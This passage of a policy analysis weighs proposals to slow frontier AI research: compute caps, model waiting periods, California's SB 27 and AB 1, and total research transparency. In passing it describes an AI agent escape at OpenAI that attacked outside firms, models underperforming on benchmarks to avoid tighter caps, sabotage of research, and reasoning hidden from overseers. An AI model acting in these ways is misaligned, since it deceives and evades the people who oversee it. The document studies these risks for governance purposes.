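Other research suggests that caps might achieve less. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogs 36 pre-training improvements used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimates how much compute each took to develop. Barnett doubts that compute caps alone would slow innovation much. However, the list leaves out reinforcement learning, which has driven much of the recent progress. A company-wide cap also limits how many experiments researchers can run at once, even if each one is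 small. Among the innovations that needed significant compute, the amount required doubled every year, so a cap should matter more for future discoveries than it would have for past ones.

### A delay of about a year

Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion" by a year. They use the term for a period of very fast progress in which AI systems improve AI. They write that a year is "most likely insufficient" to prevent an AI takeover or solve the other problems that such fast progress would create. In their view, governments should use the year to put a more durable policy in place, such as AI 2040's Plan A or the international agreement that MIRI proposes.

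The estimate assumes that the cap starts on time and that companies comply. It also assumes that better software, developed largely by AI itself, can produce an explosion in AI progress. Gan's formula gives a similar delay, but this supports the estimate only weakly because Gan borrowed the 18-month baseline from the same group and starts counting at Automated Coder, not in January 2027.

All such models need an estimate of how fast software is improving, and the data are poor. According to Epoch AI, relaxing some of the usual statistical assumptions could change some estimates nearly tenfold. Epoch AI also thinks that most software progress may come from better data rather than better algorithms. If so, a company might get around part of a cap by buying data from human experts, which requires few chips.

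*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that software alone cannot cause an intelligence explosion. In its model, the length of the tasks AI can complete grows at a rate proportional to the growth rate of compute, so halving one rate halves the other. Capping research at a constant share of a company's compute would reduce research compute once, after which it would grow as fast as the company's total compute. If the model is right, such a cap would delay progress but not permanently slow it. A government that wanted a permanent slowdown would have to keep tightening the cap or limit the growth of the company's total compute.

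### When the extra time comes

One of the main objections to a constant cap, raised by the AI Futures Project itself, is that most of the extra time comes while models are still relatively weak. The project would prefer to have that time later, when mistakes are more dangerous and more capable AI could help with safety research and government. felipecalerof similarly argues that preparation achieves the most in a "critical window", the range of capabilities just below the dangerous level. A slowdown that ends before AI reaches that range adds no time within it.

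Gan's model partly answers this objection. In it, safety knowledge reduces every later risk, so the same research is worth more if it comes early. However, Gan's baseline assumes that this knowledge remains just as useful for much stronger AI models. If techniques that work on today's models fail on their successors, research done in the early months is worth much less. When progress is slower, people also spend longer with each generation of models, including any that are already dangerous, which Gan counts as a drawback.

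There is also a practical case for starting early. A government that waits for Automated Coder might change its mind, or might still be debating whether companies have reached the milestone when they pass a more dangerous one. Some members of the AI Futures Project think strict limits today would clearly do good, and others expect a neutral or slightly positive effect, but all of them support piloting moderate limits now.

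A government could tighten the cap as models improve, but it would need a measure of capability. One candidate is Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number, so models can be compared even when the newer one gets nearly everything right on older tests. Under the AI Futures Project's plan, the government or outside evaluators would test companies' internal models as well as their public ones. If capabilities rose faster than planned, the government would require companies to devote larger shares of their computing power to customers and safety. For example, it might allow a gain of five ECI points in six months, and cut a 15% cap to 10% if a company's best model gained eight.

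Setting a company's research budget by its models' benchmark results gives the company a reason to make those models look weak. The project suggests keeping some benchmarks private and focusing the index on dangerous abilities, especially AI research. Evaluators could also train a suspect model further on research tasks to reveal any hidden ability, while automated auditors search the company's work for signs that it taught the model to underperform. According to the project, these checks would probably catch this type of cheating, but no regulator has yet tried to set research budgets this way.

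Others would adjust the limits according to risk. IFP would leave companies alone until automated research passed a specified risk threshold, then encourage them to move compute and staff to customer applications or safety. felipecalerof would raise the cap for companies with an approved safety case, giving them a reason to do safety work. Both approaches avoid slowing companies unnecessarily, but they require someone to judge the risk correctly and in time. An index is cruder but quicker, so it seems better suited to a measure that may last only a year.

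### Why not limit only the largest training runs?

A limit on large training runs would be easier to enforce than a cap on research compute, because one large job is harder to disguise than thousands of small ones. But Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that limiting training runs would create a "software overhang", a buildup of unused software progress.

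If a government bans large training runs for six months, researchers can continue to test algorithms and prepare data on smaller jobs. If training efficiency improves tenfold a year, as IFP thinks possible, it improves about threefold during the ban. When the ban ends, the same chips can do the work that three times as many did before, and companies have probably bought more chips as well. Capabilities could then jump in a single training run, giving evaluators little chance to study the steps in between. Lifland adds that China could steal the unused methods, or that they could spread to other developers. Competitors would then benefit from research that the American companies could not yet use.

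A cap on all compute used for capabilities R&D slows the discovery of these methods as well as their use. It also covers far more compute, since final training runs use only about a tenth of the R&D total on the OpenAI figures. felipecalerof would still add a limit on single runs, because a company could otherwise use its whole research allowance to train one huge model.

But an R&D cap lets companies keep accumulating chips for other uses. The example company would have 510,000 or more H100-equivalents serving customers, and if the cap ended suddenly, it could move many of them to research. The AI Futures Project calls such compute "dry tinder" and worries that it could lead to a very fast takeoff. It considers the danger greater for international agreements, which could last many years, than for a national cap that might last one year. Raising the cap gradually would reduce the risk, but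 a new government or a court could still remove it all at once.

### What customers gain and lose

Slower research delays the benefits of better models, but customers can immediately use existing ones much more. In the November example, the compute available to them rises from 210,000 to 520,000 H100-equivalents. The benefit depends on demand. Anthropic has said in a filing quoted by Gan that demand for compute has historically exceeded its capacity, but it has also warned that leased or dedicated infrastructure may not suit its needs if they change.

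A harder question for supporters of caps is whether companies need to slow capabilities research at all to do more safety work. In Gan's baseline, 50% of compute goes to capabilities research, 5% to safety and 45% to customers. Gan then keeps capabilities research at 50% and moves compute from customers to safety, especially early on. This lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, while customers lose the equivalent of about two months of service. For the same loss of service, the best rule Gan tested that also cuts capabilities research lowers the chance of catastrophe by less than one further percentage point.

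The 75% comes from an example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan set the productivity of safety research to match the project's judgment that better regulation could reduce the risk to 40%, so the percentages are not forecasts. Still, they show that someone can accept the project's assumptions without concluding that research must slow down.

The result also depends on how much compute customers have to give up. Gan finds that taking safety compute from research becomes the better option when research has a larger share, or when customers could not use the chips that research would free up at the end of the period. Anthropic's 2026 accounts suggest that at most 27% to 38% of its compute spending went to serving paying customers, and at those shares taking compute from research is the better option in Gan's model. In Dean and Larsen's example, the company's customers have even less, at 21%.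 For companies like these, the case for a cap is considerably stronger than Gan's baseline implies.

### A milder commitment

Companies that would reject a 15% cap might accept a smaller demand. In the LessWrong post *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, ptd (2026) asks companies to promise that they will devote a quarter of their compute to safety by the time their models reach 205 ECI points, and more after that. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the strongest public model at the time of the attack that ptd uses as a starting point, scored 169.

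The 25% comes from nuclear power, where safety often accounts for 20% to 30% of a plant's capital costs. The score comes from comparing two disasters. ptd puts the damage from the worst AI attack so far, a 2026 hack of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, at $3 billion to $6 billion, and the damage from Chernobyl at $700 billion. ptd assumes that danger doubles with every five points. Chernobyl's damage is about seven doublings greater, which adds 35 points to 169 and gives roughly 205. ptd admits that this is a heavy simplification.

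The promise would slow research much less than the AI Futures Project's designs. Dean and Larsen's example company would need 250,000 H100-equivalents for safety. Even if it counted none of its misuse checks toward that total and took every additional chip from capabilities, it would still have 450,000 left for capabilities, three times what a 15% cap allows. The promise would also come late. The AI Futures Project's model puts AI that outperforms top experts at about 210 points. Five points used to correspond to one doubling in the length of tasks that AI can complete, which has taken about seven months. On that trend, companies would reach the full 25% only about seven months before such AI arrives. ptd concedes that the proposal looks like "a bad joke" beside the stricter plans, but defends it as a precedent that companies might agree to.

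## Waiting periods for new models and California's SB 27

A waiting period limits which models a company may use for AI research, not how many chips it may use. For a set time after training a new model, the company may not use it to develop later models, though it may test it, serve it to customers and use it for safety work. Until the period ends, its researchers have to develop later models with the help of older ones.

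In August 2026, the AI Futures Project suggested a nine-month waiting period for new models. On November 30, Amodei proposed 60 to 90 days and said Anthropic would try 14 days. A week later, State Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27 in California, which would impose a waiting period and a cap on the largest developers. The bill leaves the length of the waiting period and the size of the cap blank.

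### How a wait slows the feedback loop

Suppose a company has just finished model A and will next develop B, C and D. Each of these takes as much research as the company could do in 12 months with the model it had before A. Each new model doubles the speed of research, so the company works at twice its original speed with A, four times with B and eight times with C.

With no waiting period, researchers use each model as soon as it is ready. Model B takes six months, C three months and D six weeks.

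Under a nine-month wait, researchers work at the original speed for nine months and get three quarters of the way to B. They may then use A, and they finish B six weeks later, at month 10.5. They cannot use B until month 19.5, and by then they have already built C using only A. D arrives at month 21, twice as late as without the wait.

| Model | No wait | 14 days | Three months | Nine months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
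| B | 6.0 | 6.2 | 7.5 | 10.5 |
| C | 9.0 | 9.5 | 12.0 | 16.5 |
| D | 10.5 | 11.2 | 15.0 | 21.0 |

The numbers are months after the company finished A. Research continues during the wait in this example, so the company loses only the extra speed that the newest model would have given it. The delay therefore depends on how much more each model speeds up research than the last. If each model made research 10% faster instead of doubling its speed, D would arrive after about 30 months without a wait, and a nine-month wait would delay it by only two and a half months.

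The AI Futures Project thinks that people who doubt that AI will soon accelerate its own development could accept a waiting period, because the wait will do companies little harm if those skeptics are right.

The rule could also let the public use a new model well before the company's own researchers do. Companies can currently use a model internally for months before releasing it. Under a waiting period, a company could earn money from B between months 10.5 and 19.5 only by selling it. The AI Futures Project expects earlier public access to help society respond to new capabilities. But the rule does not require companies to release their models, and a company that feared misuse might still withhold one.

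Waiting periods also help guard against models with goals their developers did not intend. Such a model might sabotage research or try to pass its goals on to its successor. A waiting period delays when a model capable of this gets access to the research and gives the company more time to find the problem.

### Defining the rule

Companies update their models continually, so the law has to define when the waiting period starts. Under SB 27, it would start at the most recent change to the model's weights. A company that retrained an old model to make it better at research would have to wait again.

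A variant is a freeze, which bars any model above a set level of capability from helping with AI research, whatever its age. Enforcing a waiting period doesn't require a reliable measure of capability, as a freeze does, but someone still has to judge what the model is doing. For example, asking a new model to fix an error in a training script would presumably break the rule, but the same request for a safety experiment might not.

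The AI Futures Project would ideally exempt testing, monitoring and safety research. If companies abused these exemptions, it would drop them or limit safety research to the compute whose results companies must publish.

Enforcement also requires many of the same checks as a cap. Lifland points out that auditors would have to account for all of a company's chips, since the company could run a restricted model on hidden ones. They would also need to check that the company was not getting the same help through a customer account or from a competitor's model.

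### Compared with a compute cap

A cap on R&D compute takes effect at once, because companies already use most of their compute for R&D, whereas a waiting period does little until AI is contributing a lot to research. In the AI Futures Project's model, a nine-month wait allows faster progress than minimum compute shares for customers and safety at lower capability levels, and slower progress at higher ones. A waiting period therefore partly answers the objection that a constant cap causes most of its delay while models are still weak.

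Shorter waits delay AI progress less. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) modeled a wait of 60 to 90 days starting in January 2027. The median delay was about two months for AI that fully automates AI research, and 3.5 to 5 months for AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work. With a 14-day wait, the delays were about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. Dean and Larsen estimate that a 15% compute cap, also starting in January 2027, would delay the intelligence explosion by about a year.

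These figures compare a severe cap with mild waits, so they do not show that caps are the stronger tool in general. They also come from the same group of forecasters, and Lifland says the ranges around the medians are wide.

In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) compare the two policies more directly. They judge caps to be about as good as waiting periods or slightly better, but say they may well change their minds. They wrote partly in response to the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, who prefers to block internal use of new models. Their first choice is to combine the two policies, because a cap slows research immediately and a waiting period keeps working once AI does most of the research. If one proves much easier to pass into law, they would support that one.

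### Amodei's essays

Until 2026, Amodei saw little point in slowing down. Models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so researchers could not have used the time to study the risks that mattered. Two developments changed Amodei's mind, according to the September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The July escape at OpenAI had also shown that a large group of AI agents could attack outside companies that had nothing to do with their task. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over a large share of the computers on the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

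Current models, by contrast, are good subjects for safety research. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if companies used the time to get better at making models behave as their developers intend, which is known as alignment. The essay proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress. Governments would then seek a global arrangement. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

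*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a waiting period in November as part of its principles for legislation. Amodei still rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, but wants a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. It is hard to decide which uses the limit should cover. AI companies have long used models for routine jobs such as writing code to filter training data. At the other extreme, a model might build its successor with no human involvement or understanding, which Amodei thinks no company should allow.

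A waiting period avoids having to sort every use between these extremes. It would initially last 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could make it much longer. But it would apply only to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so someone would have to decide what counts as significant. A company that improved its models in small steps might argue that none of the new models qualified. Lifland's estimates assume that the wait covers every incremental improvement, an assumption Lifland calls generous.

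### Voluntary steps by companies

Anthropic said that, as an experiment, it would begin by waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company also disclosed a delay in training. According to Lifland, the company held back a pre-training run for six weeks while other research continued. In Lifland's model, a delay like that postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because methods keep improving during the wait and the eventual model is better. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

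Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day waiting period absurdly short. Häggström supposes that once self-improvement takes off, it takes six more generations of Claude to reach the decisive level of capability. Six waits would delay this by at most 84 days, and by less in practice because older models would keep working during each wait. Häggström wants AI companies to stop altogether.

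Lifland is less dismissive, because four weeks is still a delay and Anthropic would get practice at keeping its own researchers away from its best model. That practice seems to be the experiment's main value. A company that has run a two-week wait will know which tasks are hard to classify and how often staff ask for exceptions, and a legislature that wants a longer wait will need to know both.

Amodei also hopes that competitors will copy Anthropic's safety practices, a process the essays call a "race to the top". For example, job candidates who choose Anthropic because of a particular practice put pressure on other employers to adopt it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that this happens, but objects that a company that leads on capability also pushes its competitors to build faster, and that Anthropic's best practices are still inadequate. A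 waiting period is harder to copy than most safety practices, because it slows a company's research relative to competitors that don't adopt one. A law requiring all these companies to adopt one would remove that disadvantage, at least where the law applies.

### What SB 27 would require

Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, on December 7, 2026. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) lists its sponsors as California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and two advocacy groups, Encode AI and the Secure AI Project. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) described the wider package of bills as including a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI. SB 27 itself would slow research on such AI, and the missing numbers would determine how close it came to a moratorium.

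The bill applies to a "very large frontier developer". According to Lifland and colleagues, this means a developer that has trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP and has spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI R&D, including compute and staff pay, in the past 12 months. Anthropic spent an estimated $4 billion on R&D compute in 2025, excluding salaries. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that the bill targets the five fastest-moving AI companies.

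| Date | What would begin |
|---|---|
| April 1, 2027 | A cap on the share of compute used for frontier AI R&D, and a waiting period for models above 10^25 FLOP |
| July 2027 | Powers for the Office of Emergency Services to set further limits |
| October 1, 2028 | Independent verification of companies' reports |

During the waiting period, a company could continue to train the model, evaluate it, serve it to customers or run it for safety and security. It could not use the model internally to automate frontier AI R&D, or use anything the model produced to materially improve how it designs or trains frontier models.

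SB 27 would let the Office of Emergency Services, which already receives incident reports under SB 53, cap research compute, delay or restrict the internal use of models that automate research, and require companies to devote a minimum share of their compute to reducing risk. Focal News reports that the office would adjust the caps every quarter. The legislature could therefore start with moderate caps and leave the office to tighten them. Because the office was built to handle emergencies, it would need staff who understand AI research.

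Companies would also publish monthly "frontier visibility reports" covering what their models can do, how they divide their compute, and the results of employee surveys, including how much AI speeds up employees' work. The reports would give California information on how far AI is accelerating research.

A company that broke the law would face a court order and fines. The maximum fine for each violation is $1 million a day or a percentage of global annual revenue, whichever is greater, and the bill leaves that percentage blank too. Only the attorney general could enforce the law, and there would be no criminal penalties. At $1 million a day, a single year-long violation would cost $365 million, less than a tenth of what Anthropic spent on R&D compute in 2025. A company might well pay that to stay ahead, so the deterrent depends largely on the percentage and on whether courts act quickly.

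### Ways around the bill

The most detailed criticism comes from Lifland and colleagues, who want the bill to pass and have advised the Secure AI Project on it. Their greatest concern is that the waiting period does not cover models below the 10^25 FLOP threshold. They think a new model just under the threshold could probably outperform larger models that are old enough to have completed a wait of several months. Companies would then use small new models for their research and lose little.

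How serious this is depends on how fast training methods improve. If efficiency rises tenfold a year, a new model trained with 10^25 FLOP matches a nine-month-old model trained with about 5.6 × 10^25. Companies have been training models with more than 10^26 FLOP since 2025. For an exempt model to match one of those after nine months, efficiency would have to rise about 22-fold a year. METR's finding that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before makes that rate more plausible. A company could also train a small model specifically for AI research, which would need to match the larger model only at that work.

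Lifland and colleagues recommend removing or revising the exemption. Removing it would not bring startups under the law, because the $1 billion test would still exclude them. But it would extend the waiting period to the small models that companies use for routine jobs such as filtering data. A higher bar for research ability might therefore work better than having no exemption.

The 10^25 FLOP threshold weakens the rest of the bill too. The $1 billion test counts only R&D spending on models above that threshold, so a company could move work to smaller models and perhaps escape the law entirely. Lifland and colleagues also worry that research with smaller models might not count toward the cap.

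Another criticism is that the bill counts operations but lets each developer choose how to measure them. Suppose a company has equal numbers of two kinds of chip that are equally fast at 16-bit precision. At 8-bit precision, the first kind does twice as many operations per second, while the second is no faster. If the company does all its research on the second kind, research takes 50% of its compute measured at 16 bits but only 33% measured at 8 bits. A company with only one kind of chip couldn't change its percentage this way, so the rule would be unfair as well as easy to manipulate. The bill could prevent this by setting a fixed conversion rate for each kind of chip, as Epoch AI does with H100-equivalents.

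A large developer could also get around its cap through outside companies. A startup could use the developer's newest model for AI research from the day of its release, and none of that work would count toward the cap. The developer might later buy the results or the startup. A uniform waiting period would close this route by restricting customers' research too. But developers would have to monitor their customers' use, and outside researchers would lose some of the benefit of early release.

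### Late verification and the companion bill

From April 2027 until October 2028, SB 27 would rely mostly on companies' own figures, and the state office would have no power to audit them. A company that misreported its research share would risk a fine only if an employee or a rival exposed it.

The companion bill, AB 1, could fill some of this gap. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) announced it on the same day as SB 27, with the Secure AI Project and Encode AI as co-sponsors. AB 1 would place state-assigned evaluators inside large frontier developers and strengthen whistleblower protections. It would also extend California's AI rules to more companies and to model development, according to Washenko's *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (2026).

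SB 53 requires transparency reports only when a company makes a model available to others. Under AB 1, developers would have to assess and address severe threats, including recursive self-improvement, both before using a model internally and before releasing it. The Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders to suspend a model's training, use or release. AB 1 would let the state act against a particular dangerous model, while SB 27 would slow all frontier research at the companies it covers. If both passed, AB 1's evaluators would be well placed to notice a company breaking SB 27's waiting period, provided the law let them report it.

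### Too little, too late?

Lifland and colleagues call a delay of about a year from SB 27 "quite optimistic" and fear that it will deliver much less. The numbers the bill leaves blank could end up weak. The timetable may also be too slow, even though an April start would be very fast for legislation. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, gives May 2027 as his median forecast for AI that fully automates AI research, and the analysis's other contributors expect it later that year. If they are right, independent verification would begin at least nine months after the full automation of AI research, which it was supposed to help govern.

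Their forecasts are among the earliest. METR's simple forecast puts the automation of nearly all AI research tasks in 2032, so by that forecast even October 2028 would be years early. Whichever forecast is right, the order of the dates is odd, because verification matters most when a company first has to comply with a cap. The bill could bring the two dates together.

Supporters of the bill argue that companies will not slow down on their own. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, spoke beside Becker and Bonta when they announced the bill. He said that basic safety practices exist but that companies mostly neglect them because they have no time and fear falling behind (White, 2026, *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*). Bonta had already sued OpenAI over the July hack.

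Among the large developers, Microsoft supports some legal limits. Newsweek reports that Microsoft AI head Mustafa Suleyman wants governments to define a safe frontier in law in 2027, and that a Microsoft white paper calls for graduated safeguards on autonomous AI research. Neither is an endorsement of SB 27. Amodei's proposal is closer to the bill, but its waiting period of 60 to 90 days is much shorter than the nine months the AI Futures Project suggested. The legislature could choose either.

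Opponents of regulation have so far focused on a federal draft bill with the same 10^25 FLOP threshold as SB 27. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) describes its $500 million revenue test and court orders that could stop a model for 45 days. The investor David Sacks objected that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (24/7 Wall St., 2026). Lifland and colleagues make the opposite complaint, that the 10^25 threshold lets too much through. Sacks's objection applies less to SB 27 because few startups will meet its $1 billion spending test. The Great American AI Act could be a greater obstacle to SB 27, since the discussion draft would override state laws on AI development for three years.

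## Making AI research public

SB 27's monthly reports would still not show how a company trains its models. Other proposals would reveal more, though the mildest rely on public reports about risk. Some would give auditors confidential access, or require companies to publish the safety research they do on a reserved share of their compute. The AI Futures Project goes furthest with what it calls total research transparency, which would let the public see nearly everything a company's own researchers see.

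### Reports on risk

State laws already make large developers publish summaries of their risk assessments. Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* recommends a public risk report, which compiles the evidence on how much catastrophic risk a company poses now and in the near future. A safety case instead argues that risk is below some level, so its author has little reason to dwell on contrary evidence. Redwood Research thinks that publishing only safety cases would leave people with a worse understanding of the risks.

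A company writes its own risk report too, and someone who sees only the report can't tell what is missing.

### Confidential access for auditors

Auditors can examine the evidence behind a company's report, but in AI they rarely get to see much of it. Brundage (2026) notes that AI systems face less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, corporate accounts or food supply chains.

METR's Frontier Risk Report, from May 2026, illustrates what voluntary access can and cannot achieve. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta all answered METR's questions about the risk of losing control of AI. Cotra (2026), who ran the process, describes it in *Total research transparency would be nice*.

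METR first had to decide what argument about risk it wanted to make, and then wrote a fixed list of questions to get the information that argument needed. Each question needed an obvious connection to misalignment, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend. METR could ask, for example, whether models reason in "neuralese", internal computation that people cannot read, instead of in English. All four companies said they did not use such designs. But METR could not ask a company to describe its training process in detail, so it was unlikely to discover a risk it had not already thought of. In a footnote to *Total research transparency would be nice*, a friend of Cotra's compares this to auditing a building's security without the blueprints, by asking questions like "Are you aware of any doors that might be unlocked?"

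Lawyers and communications staff then reviewed the answers, and the companies could redact whatever they liked. For months, only a small group at METR could see and discuss all the information. When METR could talk to more people, those people raised many considerations that the group had missed. Secrecy was even tighter in an earlier exercise, in which a single METR employee tested a company's safeguards from the inside. For three weeks, the employee could not tell his manager how it was going.

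Cotra's account does not show how many real dangers METR overlooked, and nobody ran the same investigation with full access for comparison. Still, new ideas came as soon as more people saw the material, which suggests that secrecy had a real downside.

That drawback came partly from access being voluntary, not from confidentiality. A law could let auditors ask open-ended questions and consult a wider group of experts without making anything public. METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic used interviews and internal data, and already went deeper than a questionnaire. Cotra expects governments will probably have to settle for a system of outside auditors, but thinks it could achieve a lot.

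### Making the evidence public

By September, OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported slowing some reinforcement learning to improve safety, and many people were discussing how auditors could verify such commitments. Cotra argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that this discussion overlooks an earlier problem, which is that nobody has a settled way to measure whether a powerful AI would try to escape human control. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but a model may have learned only to do well on them. Most of what companies say about safety is too vague for an auditor to confirm or refute.

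Cotra therefore wants outside investigators to work more like scientists than accountants. They would come up with hypotheses about risk, find ways to test them, and publish as much of the evidence as possible. Readers would have to trust that the investigators were not lying, but could draw their own conclusions from the results.

Engineers at competing companies would be among the readers. They learn about each other's methods mainly from public documents, because sharing details privately is difficult both socially and legally. Those documents are seldom detailed enough for another company to copy a safety technique and test it. Scientists outside the industry could also take a proper part in debates about safety standards. A catastrophe would harm them as much as anyone, but they gain much less from fast progress than company employees, so they would probably strike a different balance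 between safety and speed. Readers could also judge the investigators, which would make it harder for a company to get away with choosing a friendly one.

This asks much less of companies than publishing all their research, though investigators would still have to negotiate over trade secrets. METR's August report on an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face explains its methods in an appendix, but METR did not share its prompts or code. Cotra thinks a careful reader can still interpret the findings about as well as METR's staff can. The hard cases will be details that are both evidence of risk and commercially valuable, such as exactly how a company trains its models to reason.

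### Publishing safety research

Under the August design, companies would publish the safety research they do on reserved compute, which would give them less reason to use those chips for capabilities research. The AI Futures Project suggests that, by default, a company would publish the results of every job it ran on the chips and all the code, except for parts that auditors had agreed in advance it could withhold, such as code that reveals a model's architecture. Researchers who wanted to withhold more could appeal to the auditors case by case. The auditors would see the complete records and would have instructions to make sure that any progress on capabilities became public. A company could also meet the requirement by donating compute to outside safety nonprofits.

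The exceptions exist because too much openness can make safety research less useful. Suppose a company wants to know whether its monitoring software would catch its newest model sabotaging code. The most informative test would use that model and the company's production software. If the company had to publish everything involved, it might test an older model with simplified software instead, and the results might not apply to the newest one.

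But each exception makes the rule harder to enforce. With no exceptions, auditors only need to check that the company published its work. Once the company can hold back code, auditors have to judge whether that code contains a capabilities advance, the kind of judgment publication was supposed to make unnecessary.

This is why the project would begin with only about 5% of compute. The government would use this stage to work out the right exceptions, and then raise the share to perhaps 25%.

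In another version, which the project considers about as promising, companies publish nothing. Auditors would check that the reserved chips were doing safety research and estimate how much the company could gain by applying any capabilities insights to its best models. The required share would depend on that estimate. Companies could experiment freely on their real models, but the rule would rely entirely on auditors correctly valuing research that nobody else could see.

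### Total research transparency

Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project used to think openness about advanced AI would be harmful because it would intensify the race between developers. The project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, from April 2025, explains why he changed his mind. He had come to believe that developers would race about as hard as they could anyway, and that secrecy would leave a few dozen people to decide whether AI as capable as the best human experts was safe. Those people might also gain extraordinary power. The measures he proposed at the time were fairly mild. Companies would publish their internal models' benchmark results and a safety case, let employees criticize the safety case in public, and give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to the models.

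Total research transparency, part of Plan A, goes much further. In Cotra's summary, outsiders could see training code, model designs and scaling results, and run any experiment an AI researcher can run. A member of the public could rent chips in a company's research data center, experiment on a partly trained model and watch how training was going.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040 transparency plan* keeps model weights secret, along with activations (the numbers a model computes as it runs), much of the training data and some training settings. Even the company's own researchers cannot look at these directly.

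The plan relies on two kinds of data center, which companies would continue to own. Inference data centers serve customers. They run only approved models, and only verified model outputs can leave. Research data centers, where companies train models and run experiments, sort their information into three databases:

- An opaque internal database holds the weights and other protected material, which no person can view.
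- A transparent internal database holds everything else, including code, prompts and the models' written reasoning.
- A public database records all information that enters or leaves the data center. Anyone can request material from the transparent internal database, and whatever leaves becomes available to everybody.

To make the weights harder to steal, the plan limits outgoing data to about one megabyte per second and auctions off the capacity. That is roughly 86 gigabytes a day, which is plenty for code and reports. A thief who controlled the whole connection could still copy a model with 400 billion weights, stored at one byte each, in less than five days. But every outgoing byte is public, so the thief would have to disguise the weights as something else. A thief who hid them in 1% of the traffic would need about 15 months, by which time the model would probably be out of date.

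Customers would get less complete protection. Companies could serve older models without logging most conversations. For work in dangerous fields, such as designing robots or doing research relevant to engineered pandemics, companies would have to keep logs and give safety researchers access to them. Researchers would also see some logs of ordinary use of the newest models.

### Finding risks and catching rule-breakers

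One argument for this much openness is that outsiders would find risks that neither the company nor the regulator had thought to look for. Officials today rely on technical advice from employees of the companies they regulate, because hardly anyone else has the latest information. Under Plan A, academics and rival companies could examine the same evidence and publish their own analyses. Many more researchers could also work on making frontier models safe.

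How much outsiders would discover depends partly on what the plan hides. In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the AI Futures Project argues that code and training data are much easier to audit than weights, which for now are an uninterpretable mass of numbers. A commenter would rather have the weights for auditing today's models, because several good techniques for detecting misbehavior need only the weights, and developers' searches of their training data have not stopped models from cheating on tasks. One of Plan A's authors then conceded that most of the training data would be in the opaque database, where only AI systems could examine it fully. The claim that everyone could check how a company trained its models is therefore too strong, though outsiders could still run experiments on the models, which probably matters more than reading the code.

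Publishing a model's weights would be riskier than publishing its code, because removing the safety training from the weights costs little compared with the full training run that someone with only the code would have to pay for.

A second argument is that public research would make it harder for companies to break rules. A small team of auditors is likely to be overstretched, and a company can learn what they check, but it cannot predict what thousands of outsiders will look for in public logs. Cotra adds that regulators could enforce vague principles without defining every borderline case. For instance, many companies have promised not to put "too much training pressure" on their models' written reasoning, because a model under such pressure might learn to hide its intentions. Several have reported doing so by accident. If the training records were public, competitors' researchers could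 see the mistake and object immediately.

Public training records would also make it much harder to give a model a secret loyalty, which means covertly training it to serve a particular person or group. That could matter a great deal if governments and armies come to depend on these models. However, the public can inspect only the data centers that keep logs, so someone still has to make sure companies are not doing research elsewhere.

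### Less reason to seek secret advances

Companies invest in better algorithms partly because they can keep them from competitors. A company that had to share each discovery immediately would gain much less from making one. The AI Futures Project's main example is neuralese, model reasoning that people can't read. Many researchers want to keep reasoning readable, but each company has a reason to work on neuralese in case a competitor develops it first. If all research were public, a company would know that nobody else was making a serious attempt and that its own breakthrough would bring no lasting advantage. If companies showed their research only to auditors, the incentive to develop neuralese would return. A company might even try to persuade the auditors that neuralese was safer than it looked.

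Séb Krier, who works at an AI company, objects that Plan A's forced disclosure weakens property rights and discourages companies from finding the remaining algorithmic innovations. The AI Futures Project accepts that disclosure would discourage such innovation, but calls this "a feature, not a bug", since Plan A is meant to limit algorithmic progress. It also expects much lower profits for AI companies, at least in the short run.

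This reply will not persuade someone who thinks that faster progress is desirable. It also leaves out that people build on published research. Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and the whole industry then used it. Total research transparency would reduce the reward for each discovery but give many more people the means to make the next one, so progress might speed up overall if nothing else held it back. Under Plan A, governments would also limit the pace directly, so the plan does not rely on weaker incentives alone to slow progress.

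### Trade secrets and embarrassing results

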